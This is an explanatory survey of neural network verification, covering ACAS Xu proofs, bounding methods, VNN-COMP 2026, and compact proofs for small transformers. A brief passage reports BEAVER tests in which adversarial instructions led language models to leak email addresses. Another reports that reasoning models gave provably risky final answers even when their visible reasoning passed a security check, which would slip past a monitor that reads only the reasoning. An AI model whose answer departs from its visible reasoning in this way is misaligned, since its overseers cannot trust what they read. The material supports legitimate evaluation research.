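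Engineers had tested the system on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the tested points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of the networks with a program that searches for an input that violates the property. If the program shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. The table lists seven of the properties. The other three each concerned a single network, and all held.

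| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Violated by 35, proved for 1 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all | 11 hours |
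| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The violation in the last row confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, so the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the second row did not lead to such a plan. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable.

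A proof takes longer when it has to cover more inputs. Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to the inputs could change a network's advice. Around one test point, proving that they could not took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 in each input, and about 4 hours for changes of up to 0.1.

### Bounding a whole range of inputs

The neurons in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two of them is enough to show how a proof works:

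y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

When x is positive, only the first neuron is on, and when x is negative, only the second is. The output y is therefore the absolute value of x, and its true maximum is 1. Suppose the specification requires y to stay below 1.5.

Interval propagation carries a lower and an upper bound on each quantity through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound but too loose to prove that y is below 1.5, because the calculation doesn't account for the two neurons never being on together.

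Splitting the range at x = 0 lets the calculation use that fact. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0, so y is at most 1. In the other half, the neurons swap roles and y is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

Linear bounds can often avoid the split by keeping track of how each neuron depends on x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, which meets it at both ends of the range. In the same way, ReLU(−x) never rises above (−x + 1)/2. Adding the two lines gives

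y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels, and the bound is exact. More generally, if a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least α × z, where the verifier can choose any α from 0 to 1.

That choice matters in a slightly different network:

g = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1

The true maximum of g is 0.5. To bound g from above, a verifier needs an upper line for the first neuron and a lower line for the second, which gives g ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5). With α = 0, the right-hand side can reach 1. With α = 0.5, the x cancels and leaves 0.75, the tightest bound any α gives. So the verifier can prove that g is below 0.8, but to prove that it is below 0.6, it has to split the input range at x = 0. For negative x, both neurons output 0, so g is 0. For positive x, the first neuron outputs x,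 and choosing α = 1 for the second gives the bound x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats these steps automatically. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines it with linear bounds. In outline, the method works as follows:

1. Compute linear bounds for the whole set of inputs, using gradients to find the values of α that make them tightest.
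2. If the bounds prove the property, stop.
3. If a search finds an input that violates the property, report it and stop.
4. Otherwise, split the problem in two, for example by assuming that a certain neuron is on in one half and off in the other, and repeat the process for each half.

The β in the tool's name is the multiplier it uses to apply these assumptions. In the half where a neuron is on, its input z cannot be negative, so the verifier can add β × z to an upper bound for any nonnegative β and the bound will still be correct. It searches for the β that lowers the bound most.

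Each split can double the work. A network with 300 neurons has 2^300 combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10^90. In practice, most branches end early. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled the rest. For the first property in the table, their program needed about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks.

No known method is fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so such a method would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. One set of test problems in the competition turns logical formulas into networks. Each input stands for a variable that is true (1) or false (0). One half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half flags any input strictly between 0 and 1. The network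 can output "true" without a flag exactly when some combination of values satisfies the formula.

Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 of these problems, which had up to 100 variables. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the hardest cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2026 paper, gives NP-hardness as the reason verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, meaning they never prove anything false but sometimes fail to reach an answer. Knowing how a network works can make a proof much shorter.

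### Adding up the probability of each region

Few useful networks are right on every input, so an evaluator may want to know how often a network fails. In *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024) explain why strict guarantees can be impossible. Every classifier has a boundary where its answer changes. If inputs close to that boundary can occur, a tiny change to some of them will alter the answer, so no one can prove that the classifier is robust to tiny changes on every input. Morettin et al. instead propose proving that a property holds with at least a stated probability.

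One way to do this is to divide the inputs into regions and apply the same bounds to each. Some regions are shown to be safe throughout, some are shown to be unsafe throughout, and the rest stay undecided. If the safe regions have a total probability of 90%, the unsafe ones 4% and the undecided ones 6%, the failure rate is between 4% and 10%. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes an algorithm of this kind that uses boxes as the regions because their probabilities are easy to calculate.

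The first toy network shows how the range narrows. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network fails when y is above 0.8. The true failure rate is then 20%. The verifier first splits the interval into eight equal pieces, then keeps halving the undecided ones.

| Width of the undecided pieces | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided | Failure rate lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
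| 1/4 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% and 25% |
| 1/8 | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% and 25% |
| 1/16 | 75% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 18.75% and 25% |
| 1/32 | 78.1% | 18.75% | 3.1% | 18.75% and 21.9% |

The verifier can stop at any row and the bounds will still be sound. But the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, halving every side of a box produces 32 smaller boxes. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so halving every side produces 2^3072 boxes.

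*BaB-prob* (2025) instead splits on whether a neuron's input is positive or negative, so the number of splits doesn't depend directly on the number of inputs. The resulting regions aren't boxes, and their probabilities are harder to calculate, so the algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability for each branch. After every split, it adds up the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, and it stops once the two totals are enough to determine whether the network meets the required probability.

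Calculating an exact failure rate can be harder than finding a failure. Suppose each input to one of the networks built from logical formulas is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The probability that the network outputs "true" is then the share of input combinations that satisfy the formula, and calculating it exactly amounts to counting those combinations. Computer scientists believe that this counting is harder in general than determining whether any such combination exists. Morettin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that probabilistic verification was still at an early stage, with methods limited to particular kinds of model or property.

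In their framework, the specification includes an input distribution, which is uniform by default. For ACAS Xu, a uniform distribution would give a near miss at an improbable angle the same weight as a common encounter.

Ordinary testing often gives a narrower range than proof. If a network's true failure rate is 5%, 10,000 random tests will usually estimate it to within half a percentage point, while the sound bounds in the earlier example were six points apart. Proof works better when failures are very rare or absent. If a verifier proves every region safe, the failure rate is exactly zero.

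### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives guarantees for much larger networks, but they hold with a stated level of confidence rather than certainty. The method adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If a network classifies all 1,000 noisy copies of a picture as "stop sign", the evaluator can use the rule of three to claim with 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of all possible noisy copies would get that answer.

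A theorem converts this share into a distance. If at least a share p of the noisy copies get the same answer, and the noise in each pixel is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then the most common answer stays the same for every picture within a distance of

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75. If σ is 0.25, the distance is about 0.69. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixels.

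The evaluator only has to run the network, so its size hardly matters and nobody needs to see the weights. However, the guarantee applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies of a picture. The original network, run once on the clean picture, could still make a mistake that the vote avoids.

### How large a network can be

The annual competition for verifiers provides the best evidence on scale. In the main part of the 2026 round, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182. The table shows its results on five kinds of network.

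| Networks | Weights in each | Time limit per problem | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers of sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 proved and 662 violated, out of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 proved and 47 violated, out of 186 |
| Vision transformers | About 70,000 | 100 seconds | 123 proved, out of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 proved and 33 violated, out of 200 |
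| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 proved, out of 18 |

The 186 ACAS Xu problems use the same ten properties as in 2017, when some checks took days or never finished. Three tools now solve all the problems.

The number of weights in a network doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The VGG16 proofs cover small changes to the pixels of particular pictures, sometimes to only one pixel. A proof about every possible picture would be a different task. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, which are harder to bound. Their success rate also looks low partly because the people who set these problems left out pictures that a simple method could already verify.

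Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems. These proofs may be right, but ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition. The designers had also removed pictures for which they could find a violation, and they warn that the remaining pictures may therefore not expose a faulty verifier.

A sound method can still give a wrong answer if the software has a bug. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one, while a tool that came last gave 955, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. Rounding can also cause errors, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their program did not strictly guarantee soundness because it used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate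 program can check.

### Bounds for language models

Language models are transformers too, but far larger than the ones in the competition. Even GPT-2, which is small and old, has 124 million weights. Its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only queries the model would have to try all of them in the worst case. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a structured set of inputs, such as prompts that follow a simple grammar.

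*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2's choice of next word survives small changes to the numbers that represent an individual input. At one size of change, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. Its calculation involves an approximation, which the researchers allow for with a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 would have certified 54% but produced some wrong certificates, so they raised it to 2. They found no errors at 2, but a factor chosen in this way does not guarantee that the bound holds. By the rule of three, zero errors in 50 independent samples is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

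*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) obtains sound bounds for much larger models by dividing up the possible replies to one prompt. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. BEAVER builds a tree of partial replies and always extends the most probable one. When a reply is complete, a fixed program checks whether it breaks a rule.

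The bounds follow from the same addition as before. If the complete replies that obey the rule have a total probability of 60%, those that break it 15% and the unfinished ones 25%, then the probability that the model breaks the rule is between 15% and 40%. BEAVER labels a prompt "risky" if it can prove that this probability is above 10%, as in this example, "safe" if it can prove that it is at most 10%, and "open" otherwise.

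Wadhwa and colleagues applied BEAVER to five models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights. When the task was to continue a provocative text, BEAVER proved Gemma-3-12B risky on 281 of 300 prompts and safe on one. It proved Qwen3-4B risky on 54 and safe on 142, and left the other 104 undecided. In a test on insecure code, it left 143 prompts undecided for Qwen3-4B. Each prompt took about two minutes. On the provocative texts, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as random sampling, which keeps drawing the same probable replies.

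These results require no analysis of how the models work. BEAVER needs only next-token probabilities, so it is a grey-box method in the classification by Casper and colleagues. It avoids the usual limits on model size because it considers one prompt at a time and only short replies, of at most 32 tokens in these tests. The number of probable replies grows quickly with length, and an AI agent that works for an hour writes far more than 32 tokens.

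Wadhwa and colleagues return to sampling for statements about many prompts. They drew 300 prompts at random from a set of requests combined with adversarial instructions, and tested whether the five models would reveal leaked email addresses. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the full set are risky for each model. The bound for each prompt is sound, but the 42% bound is statistical because it extrapolates from the sample.

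They also applied the method to two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still provably risky 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have missed these failures.

### The specification and the model of the world

Some researchers want to extend proofs from networks to everything an AI system does. In their programme, guaranteed safe AI, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines the acceptable outcomes. A verifier then has to prove that, in the world model, the actions lead only to acceptable outcomes, or that they do so with high probability.

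Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, argues that the specification and the world model are the harder part. A proof is about symbols, so it can guarantee something about physical events only if we have accurate rules for how those events unfold and accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Nobody has either for a human body or a whole society, and better verifiers would not supply them.

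ACAS Xu supports his argument, even though its five measurable inputs and clear purpose should make it an easy case. The property that 35 networks violated turned out to be a poor description of what the engineers wanted. The properties that held are about scores and advice. Katz and colleagues did not verify that following the advice avoids collisions, which they left to future work. Proving that would require modeling how both aircraft move, how accurate the sensors are and how quickly each aircraft responds.

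Specifications for language are even less certain. In the competition's sentence problems, each specification is a box of numbers drawn around several rewordings of a sentence, and the classifier must give the same answer everywhere in the box. Many points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 violations may be harmless. A rewording outside the box could also cause a failure that the proof does not cover. Similarly, BEAVER's bounds on toxic replies apply to what another classifier scores as toxic.

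Critics also point out that chip designers can formally verify only small parts of a design and must test the rest, even though they build chips to behave like the symbols in a proof.

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI accept that testing works well when the tests resemble actual use and mistakes are easy to fix, but they worry about attackers. Finding the inputs that tests leave out used to take rare skill, but AI systems could make it easy. Advocates therefore want proofs for the software and hardware that an attacker could exploit. This argument works well for a component such as a program that reads files, where engineers can state precisely what it should do, but it doesn't address Dickson's point about the physical world.

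A conservative world model partly answers it. The model doesn't have to predict what another aircraft will do if it allows for every turn the aircraft could physically make, because a proof that covers all of those turns also covers the one that happens. But looser assumptions make the property harder to prove, and sometimes make it false. Someone also has to know the limits on behavior, which are easier to establish for an aircraft than for a person reading a persuasive message.

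Advocates also expect AI to make proofs much less work to produce. The 2026 competition offers some support. Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it in the main part of the competition. They could check its counterexamples by running the networks. A specification or world model written by an AI system would be harder to check, because someone would have to compare it with what people want and with how the world behaves.

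## Accuracy proofs for a small transformer

The verifiers in the previous section work on many different networks, so they don't use what a person has learned about how a particular one works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how a very small transformer does its task, then used their explanation to prove how often the model is right. Their proofs cover every input the model can receive, while most proofs about neural networks cover only small changes to one input.

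### The task and the model

The task, Max-of-K, is to name the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K is 4 and each number is an integer from 0 to 63, so there are 64^4 (about 16.8 million) equally likely inputs.

The model is a transformer reduced to a single attention head, the component that decides how much each part of the input influences the output. It has about 8,300 weights and processes an input as follows:

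1. It converts each of the four numbers into a list of 32 activations.
2. The attention head gives each position a score, which depends on the number there and on the last number in the input. It then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1.
3. The model averages information from the four positions using these weights and adds some information directly from the last number. From the result it computes 64 output scores, one for each possible answer, and the highest score wins.

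Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, or seeds. Each copy saw 384,000 random examples, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. The copies averaged 99.92% accuracy on all inputs.

The researchers then studied the weights of one copy and confirmed their findings on the rest. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so for the input 10, 20, 23, 24 about 77% of the weight goes to 24, 22% to 23 and less than 1% to the other two. The model raises the output scores of the numbers in proportion to their attention weights, in effect copying the largest one to the output. The order of the numbers has almost no effect. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this rarely matters, because all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 7,000.

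### Checking every input

The simplest proof of the model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million inputs and count the correct answers. Because this checks every input, it is a valid proof and gives the exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues estimate that it takes about 2^47, or 140 trillion, arithmetic operations, which a computer can do in a minute or two.

But each extra number in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64. For Max-of-20, the same proof would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 10^21 times the computation used to train GPT-3.

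A shorter proof consists of a program that reads the model's weights and returns a percentage, and a mathematical argument that this percentage is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs, not counting the time people spend finding the proof. The shortest proof gives only the useless bound that accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no computation.

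### Treating many inputs together

The first shortcut relies on the model getting its answer by giving most of the attention weight to one number. Suppose the input is 12, 37, 50, 20, and the model might wrongly answer 37. For a given last number, each position adds a separate amount to a score for that wrong answer, and the model avoids the mistake if the total is negative. If the 50 contributes −10, the 37 contributes 3, and the 12 and the 20 contribute 1 each, the total is −5, so the model does not answer 37.

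A proof can reach this conclusion without examining that input. Replacing the 12 with a second 37 gives a total of −10 + 3 + 3 + 1 = −3, which is still negative. Since 12 contributes less than 37, the original total must be even lower. For some other wrong answer, 12 might contribute more than 37, and then the input with two 12s gives the upper bound instead. So if the model is right on the inputs with a repeated number, it is also right on the input with both 12 and 37.

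The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For each combination it assumes the least favourable order. The number of cases grows with 64^3 instead of 64^4, so the researchers call this the cubic proof. The program also calculates each part's contribution once and reuses it. The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3% and takes about 34 million operations. Checking every input would take 4 million times as many. The missing 4.6 points are mostly inputs that the model gets right but the proof cannot settle.

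Gross told Daniel Filan in a March 2025 podcast interview, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that the only insight the cubic proof requires is that the model finds the answer by attending to a single number. For longer inputs, the proof guarantees accuracy of at least 94.1% for Max-of-5, 91.4% for Max-of-10 and 88.4% for Max-of-20, and it takes less than two minutes.

Still shorter proofs avoid going through every combination of three numbers. They also rely on the fact that a number's attention weight rises with its size and hardly depends on the last number in the input. The program can choose a gap, such as 5, and group all numbers at least 5 below the largest. If the model would still be right with every number in the group doing as much harm as the most harmful one, the program has covered the whole group at once. The program counts an input as an error when another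 number is too close to the largest. This proof takes about 2 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 70.2%.

The result depends heavily on how the program combines worst cases. Suppose the model's lead over a wrong answer is the sum of two parts. If the largest number is 40, the first part is 10 and the second is 0 or 1. If it is 41, the first part is 0 and the second is 10 or 11. The lead is never below 10, but adding the lowest value of each part gives 0, because the lowest first part comes from 41 and the lowest second part comes from 40. The program avoids this by moving the average of the second part (0.5 for 40 and 10.5 for 41) into the first. The first part is then 10.5 in both cases and what remains of the second is at least −0.5, so the bound is 10. Without this step, the 70.2% guarantee falls to 34.9%.

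| Proof | Knowledge of the model it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | None | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | One number gets most of the attention weight | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | Attention weight rises with size and hardly depends on the last number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with simplified attention scores and a simplified direct path from the last number | Simple patterns describe both almost completely | 2 million | 61.0% |
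| The same, with cruder limits on the errors from simplifying | The same | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The guarantee in the last row amounts to about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

Even the cubic proof is a worse way to measure this model's accuracy than ordinary testing. An evaluator who tested 10,000 random inputs and saw eight errors could be 95% confident that the accuracy was above 99.8%. But the proof handles inputs case by case, so the evaluator can give more weight to the cases that matter more without writing a new proof, although the bound may get worse.

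### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied all of them to the 151 models. One strategy checked every input, another was the cubic proof, and the remaining 100 were variants of the shorter proofs. The researchers also tested 604 more models on longer inputs or a larger range of numbers.

They first found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model. To measure how much a proof leaves unexplained, they counted the values that had to be looked up rather than deduced. Checking every input leaves about a billion values unexplained, because it treats the model as a table of 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 unexplained, and the shorter proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000.

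This correlation comes partly from how the measure is defined, since a proof that looks up fewer values usually has less to compute. It also largely disappears among the shortest proofs, some of which leave half as many values unexplained as others but take slightly more operations.

Better evidence comes from the part of the proof about copying, which the researchers could not shorten. They also did not understand how the model copies 64 different numbers using only 32 activations. The simplifications in the lower rows of the table saved little because the program still had to multiply out the copying step in full. The researchers also learned about the model from some of the proofs. When they replaced the direct contribution of each last number with the average over all last numbers, the bound hardly changed, so that contribution must be nearly the same for every last number.

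The second finding was that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Many of the short proofs treat the 64-by-64 table of attention scores as a single pattern, in which every row is the same and the scores rise with the size of the number. In a typical model, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest one. Models with a higher ratio matched the explanation more closely and tended to have tighter bounds, even for proofs of equal length. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

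Across all the strategies, however, proofs that used more understanding of the model tended to have worse bounds. Researchers use their understanding to simplify the model, and every simplification loses some detail. The fair comparison is between proofs of similar length, and among those a better explanation improves the bound.

### Structureless noise

The bounds fall so steeply because of small parts of the computation that follow no pattern anyone can find, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. In practice these parts mostly cancel out, but a proof can't rely on that.

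Suppose the correct answer leads a wrong one by 1.0 according to the researchers' explanation, which leaves out many small terms, each +0.01 or −0.01 depending on the input. If the signs behave like coin tosses, the sum of these terms is typically about 0.01 times the square root of their number in size. A proof that uses no information about the signs has to cover the case where every term favours the wrong answer.

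| Unexplained terms | Typical size of their sum | Worst case | Lead that a proof can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 10 | None |

With 1,000 terms, the noise would overturn the correct answer on only about 0.08% of inputs, but the proof can't guarantee that the model is right on any input. Calculating the signs exactly would solve this, but they change with the input, so the program would have to go through the inputs one by one again.

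Something similar happened in the real model. Its table of attention scores is the product of four smaller tables, and simplifying that product causes only a small error. But the shortest proofs have to avoid multiplying the four tables together, so the researchers tried simplifying each one separately. When they assumed the four errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound on accuracy became useless.

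Multiplying tables together is practical even in a large model, as Gross conceded when Filan pressed him. But large models have nonlinear steps between the multiplications, such as the ReLUs in the previous section. The program then must account for how the errors might switch neurons on or off in combination, and the work approaches that of running the model on every input.

Gross compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. A biologist would normally describe the processes that cause growth. To prove that the person will grow, the biologist would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that could stop growth, including those lethal in tiny doses.

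### Scoring an explanation by surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on Max-of-K, concluded that proof is the wrong standard for large networks. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour being verified. Mathematicians often can't prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although they expect it to be true.

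ARC proposes to assume there is no structure unless someone has pointed it out, and to make a best guess on that basis. In the example with 1,000 small terms, the guess would be a failure rate of 0.08%. This is a heuristic estimate, so a later discovery can overturn it, such as finding that the terms all have the same sign on certain inputs.

Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, drafted an estimate of this kind for the Max-of-K model. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. ARC reports that the results were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds. Anyone can check this by trying every input, because the model is so small. An evaluator of a large model would instead have to judge whether the search for structure had been thorough enough.

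ARC therefore needs a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one, and suggests counting surprise:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC measures both in bits. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit and ten heads in a row have 10. The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation assumes, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those facts. The terms correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but they can be added because both are in bits.

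ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves receive the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

- With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total is 256 bits.
- The first observation is that the last gate is an OR, which costs 1 bit because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three times in four, so each output now carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415, bits. The total is 1 + 256 × 0.415, or about 107.25 bits.
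- The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern. At the first layer, an input has a NOT gate in one half exactly when it lacks one in the other, and at later layers the two halves match. Noting this for 15 pairs costs 15 more bits. It implies that the two halves tend to disagree slightly, which raises the chance of "true" to 78.125%. The total is 16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or about 107.17 bits.
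- Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR. Noting this for seven pairs costs 7 more bits. Together, these patterns make one half the exact opposite of the other, so one of them is always true and the final OR gate always outputs "true". No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and making the other its opposite, so there was no further pattern to find. The final explanation is a proof, but the scoring doesn't require explanations to be proofs. For a circuit that scrambles its inputs like a cryptographic function, the best explanation might be that its outputs look random.

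The pattern of NOT gates is essential to the final answer, but by itself it lowers total surprise by less than a tenth of a bit. A search that adds one observation at a time and keeps only clear improvements could easily discard it. ARC hopes to find explanations automatically by adjusting their parameters to reduce total surprise, and such a search would have to handle steps that are useful only in combination.

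### Networks that combine permutations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) next tested compact proofs on a task where researchers disagreed about how the networks worked. The network receives two permutations, or ways of rearranging five objects, and has to name the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

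Chughtai and colleagues proposed one explanation of such networks in 2023, and Stander and colleagues proposed a different one in 2024. Wu and colleagues found that both groups had identified real patterns in individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. In Wu and colleagues' account, the score of a candidate answer depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, whichever two permutations the network received. An ideal network of this kind would behave the same way on all 14,400 inputs, so checking one would be enough.

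Real networks only approximate the ideal, so the proof has to account for the difference:

1. The program builds the ideal network that the explanation describes.
2. It calculates how far the correct answer leads every wrong one in the ideal network.
3. For each input, it calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones.
4. It counts the inputs on which the lead is larger than that limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

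The program has to be sound even if the explanation is false. A bad explanation makes the limit in the third step large, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy but can't make the guarantee wrong.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks with one hidden layer. Their program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. The time saved doesn't matter in practice at this size, but it would grow with the number of permutations. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. The average guarantee was only 50.4%, because the program proved nothing about roughly half of the networks. A proof based on the explanation by Stander and colleagues guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

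When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of the networks did not work the way the researchers had described. Some lacked part of the expected structure, and others used an apparently inferior solution with larger weights. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The researchers looked for these problems after seeing the low bounds, so the 91.7% describes the networks they understood and does not predict the result for a new network. But by examining the failed proofs, they found a gap in their understanding that they might otherwise have missed.

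Researchers often test an explanation instead by altering part of a network and checking whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Stander and colleagues tested their explanation this way, but when Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on a network for which it could not be true, the results still tended to support it. A high bound is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than passing such tests. A low bound counts less strongly against an explanation, because the researchers may have translated a good explanation into a poor proof.

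*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a review of ways to judge explanations of neural networks, notes that compact proofs assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, and that they can be applied to explanations obtained by any other method.

### What limits the method

People wrote all of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) notes that researchers have also obtained useful bounds for a transformer that does modular addition, but calls writing proofs by hand the key bottleneck for larger models. It explores a more automatic approach based on crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of all of a model's layers at once. The program would check how individual features and pairs of features affect the output, instead of running the model on every input.

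When Gross spoke to Filan, he was advising work on this approach and expected the resulting bounds to be almost certainly useless as guarantees. He mainly wanted to use the calculation to find which features interact in ways the crosscoder does not explain. The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and neither man could say during the interview whether the method would take less computation than running the model on the whole dataset.

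According to Gross, even in the small models, bounding errors took up essentially all of the Max-of-K and permutation proofs, while calculations about the ideal model took up very little. Errors also grow from layer to layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that tracking them one layer at a time stops working after a single layer. Its method works across more layers by approximating the whole stack at once, but only for small changes to a given input.

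Gross does not expect compact proofs with useful bounds for models as companies deploy them. He thinks the most one could do is run the model on nearly every input and skip a few near-duplicates, such as the same sentence with one word capitalised differently. He is more hopeful about changing the models. For very high-stakes uses, a developer could train a model further to suppress the noise or fit a partial explanation more closely, and then prove something about the result. He sees no fundamental obstacle to this but expects it to be difficult and costly.

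Filan also raised the problem of what to prove, since a guarantee of average accuracy does little to rule out a rare disaster. Gross suggested proving something weaker about a very broad range of inputs, for example that a second AI model would judge every output safe. He would not trust that judgment by itself, but he hopes that a short enough proof would reveal why the outputs look safe, so that people could see whether the reason was a good one. This would work only if the parts of the model that make its outputs look safe are largely the same parts that make them safe, and proofs about a model that finds the largest of four numbers can't test that.

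## Estimating rare outputs of small language models

Random testing would probably miss a failure that occurs on one input in a billion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), a paper from ARC, compares four methods for estimating the probability of such a failure without having to observe one. It tests them on models small enough that the researchers could check the estimates.

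Wu and Hilton call the problem low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a certain property, given the model and a precisely defined input distribution. Their main concern was that rare failures can become common if the inputs change after testing.

### A test with known answers

They studied whether the model would output one particular token, the target, as the next token. The model always output the token with the highest score, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

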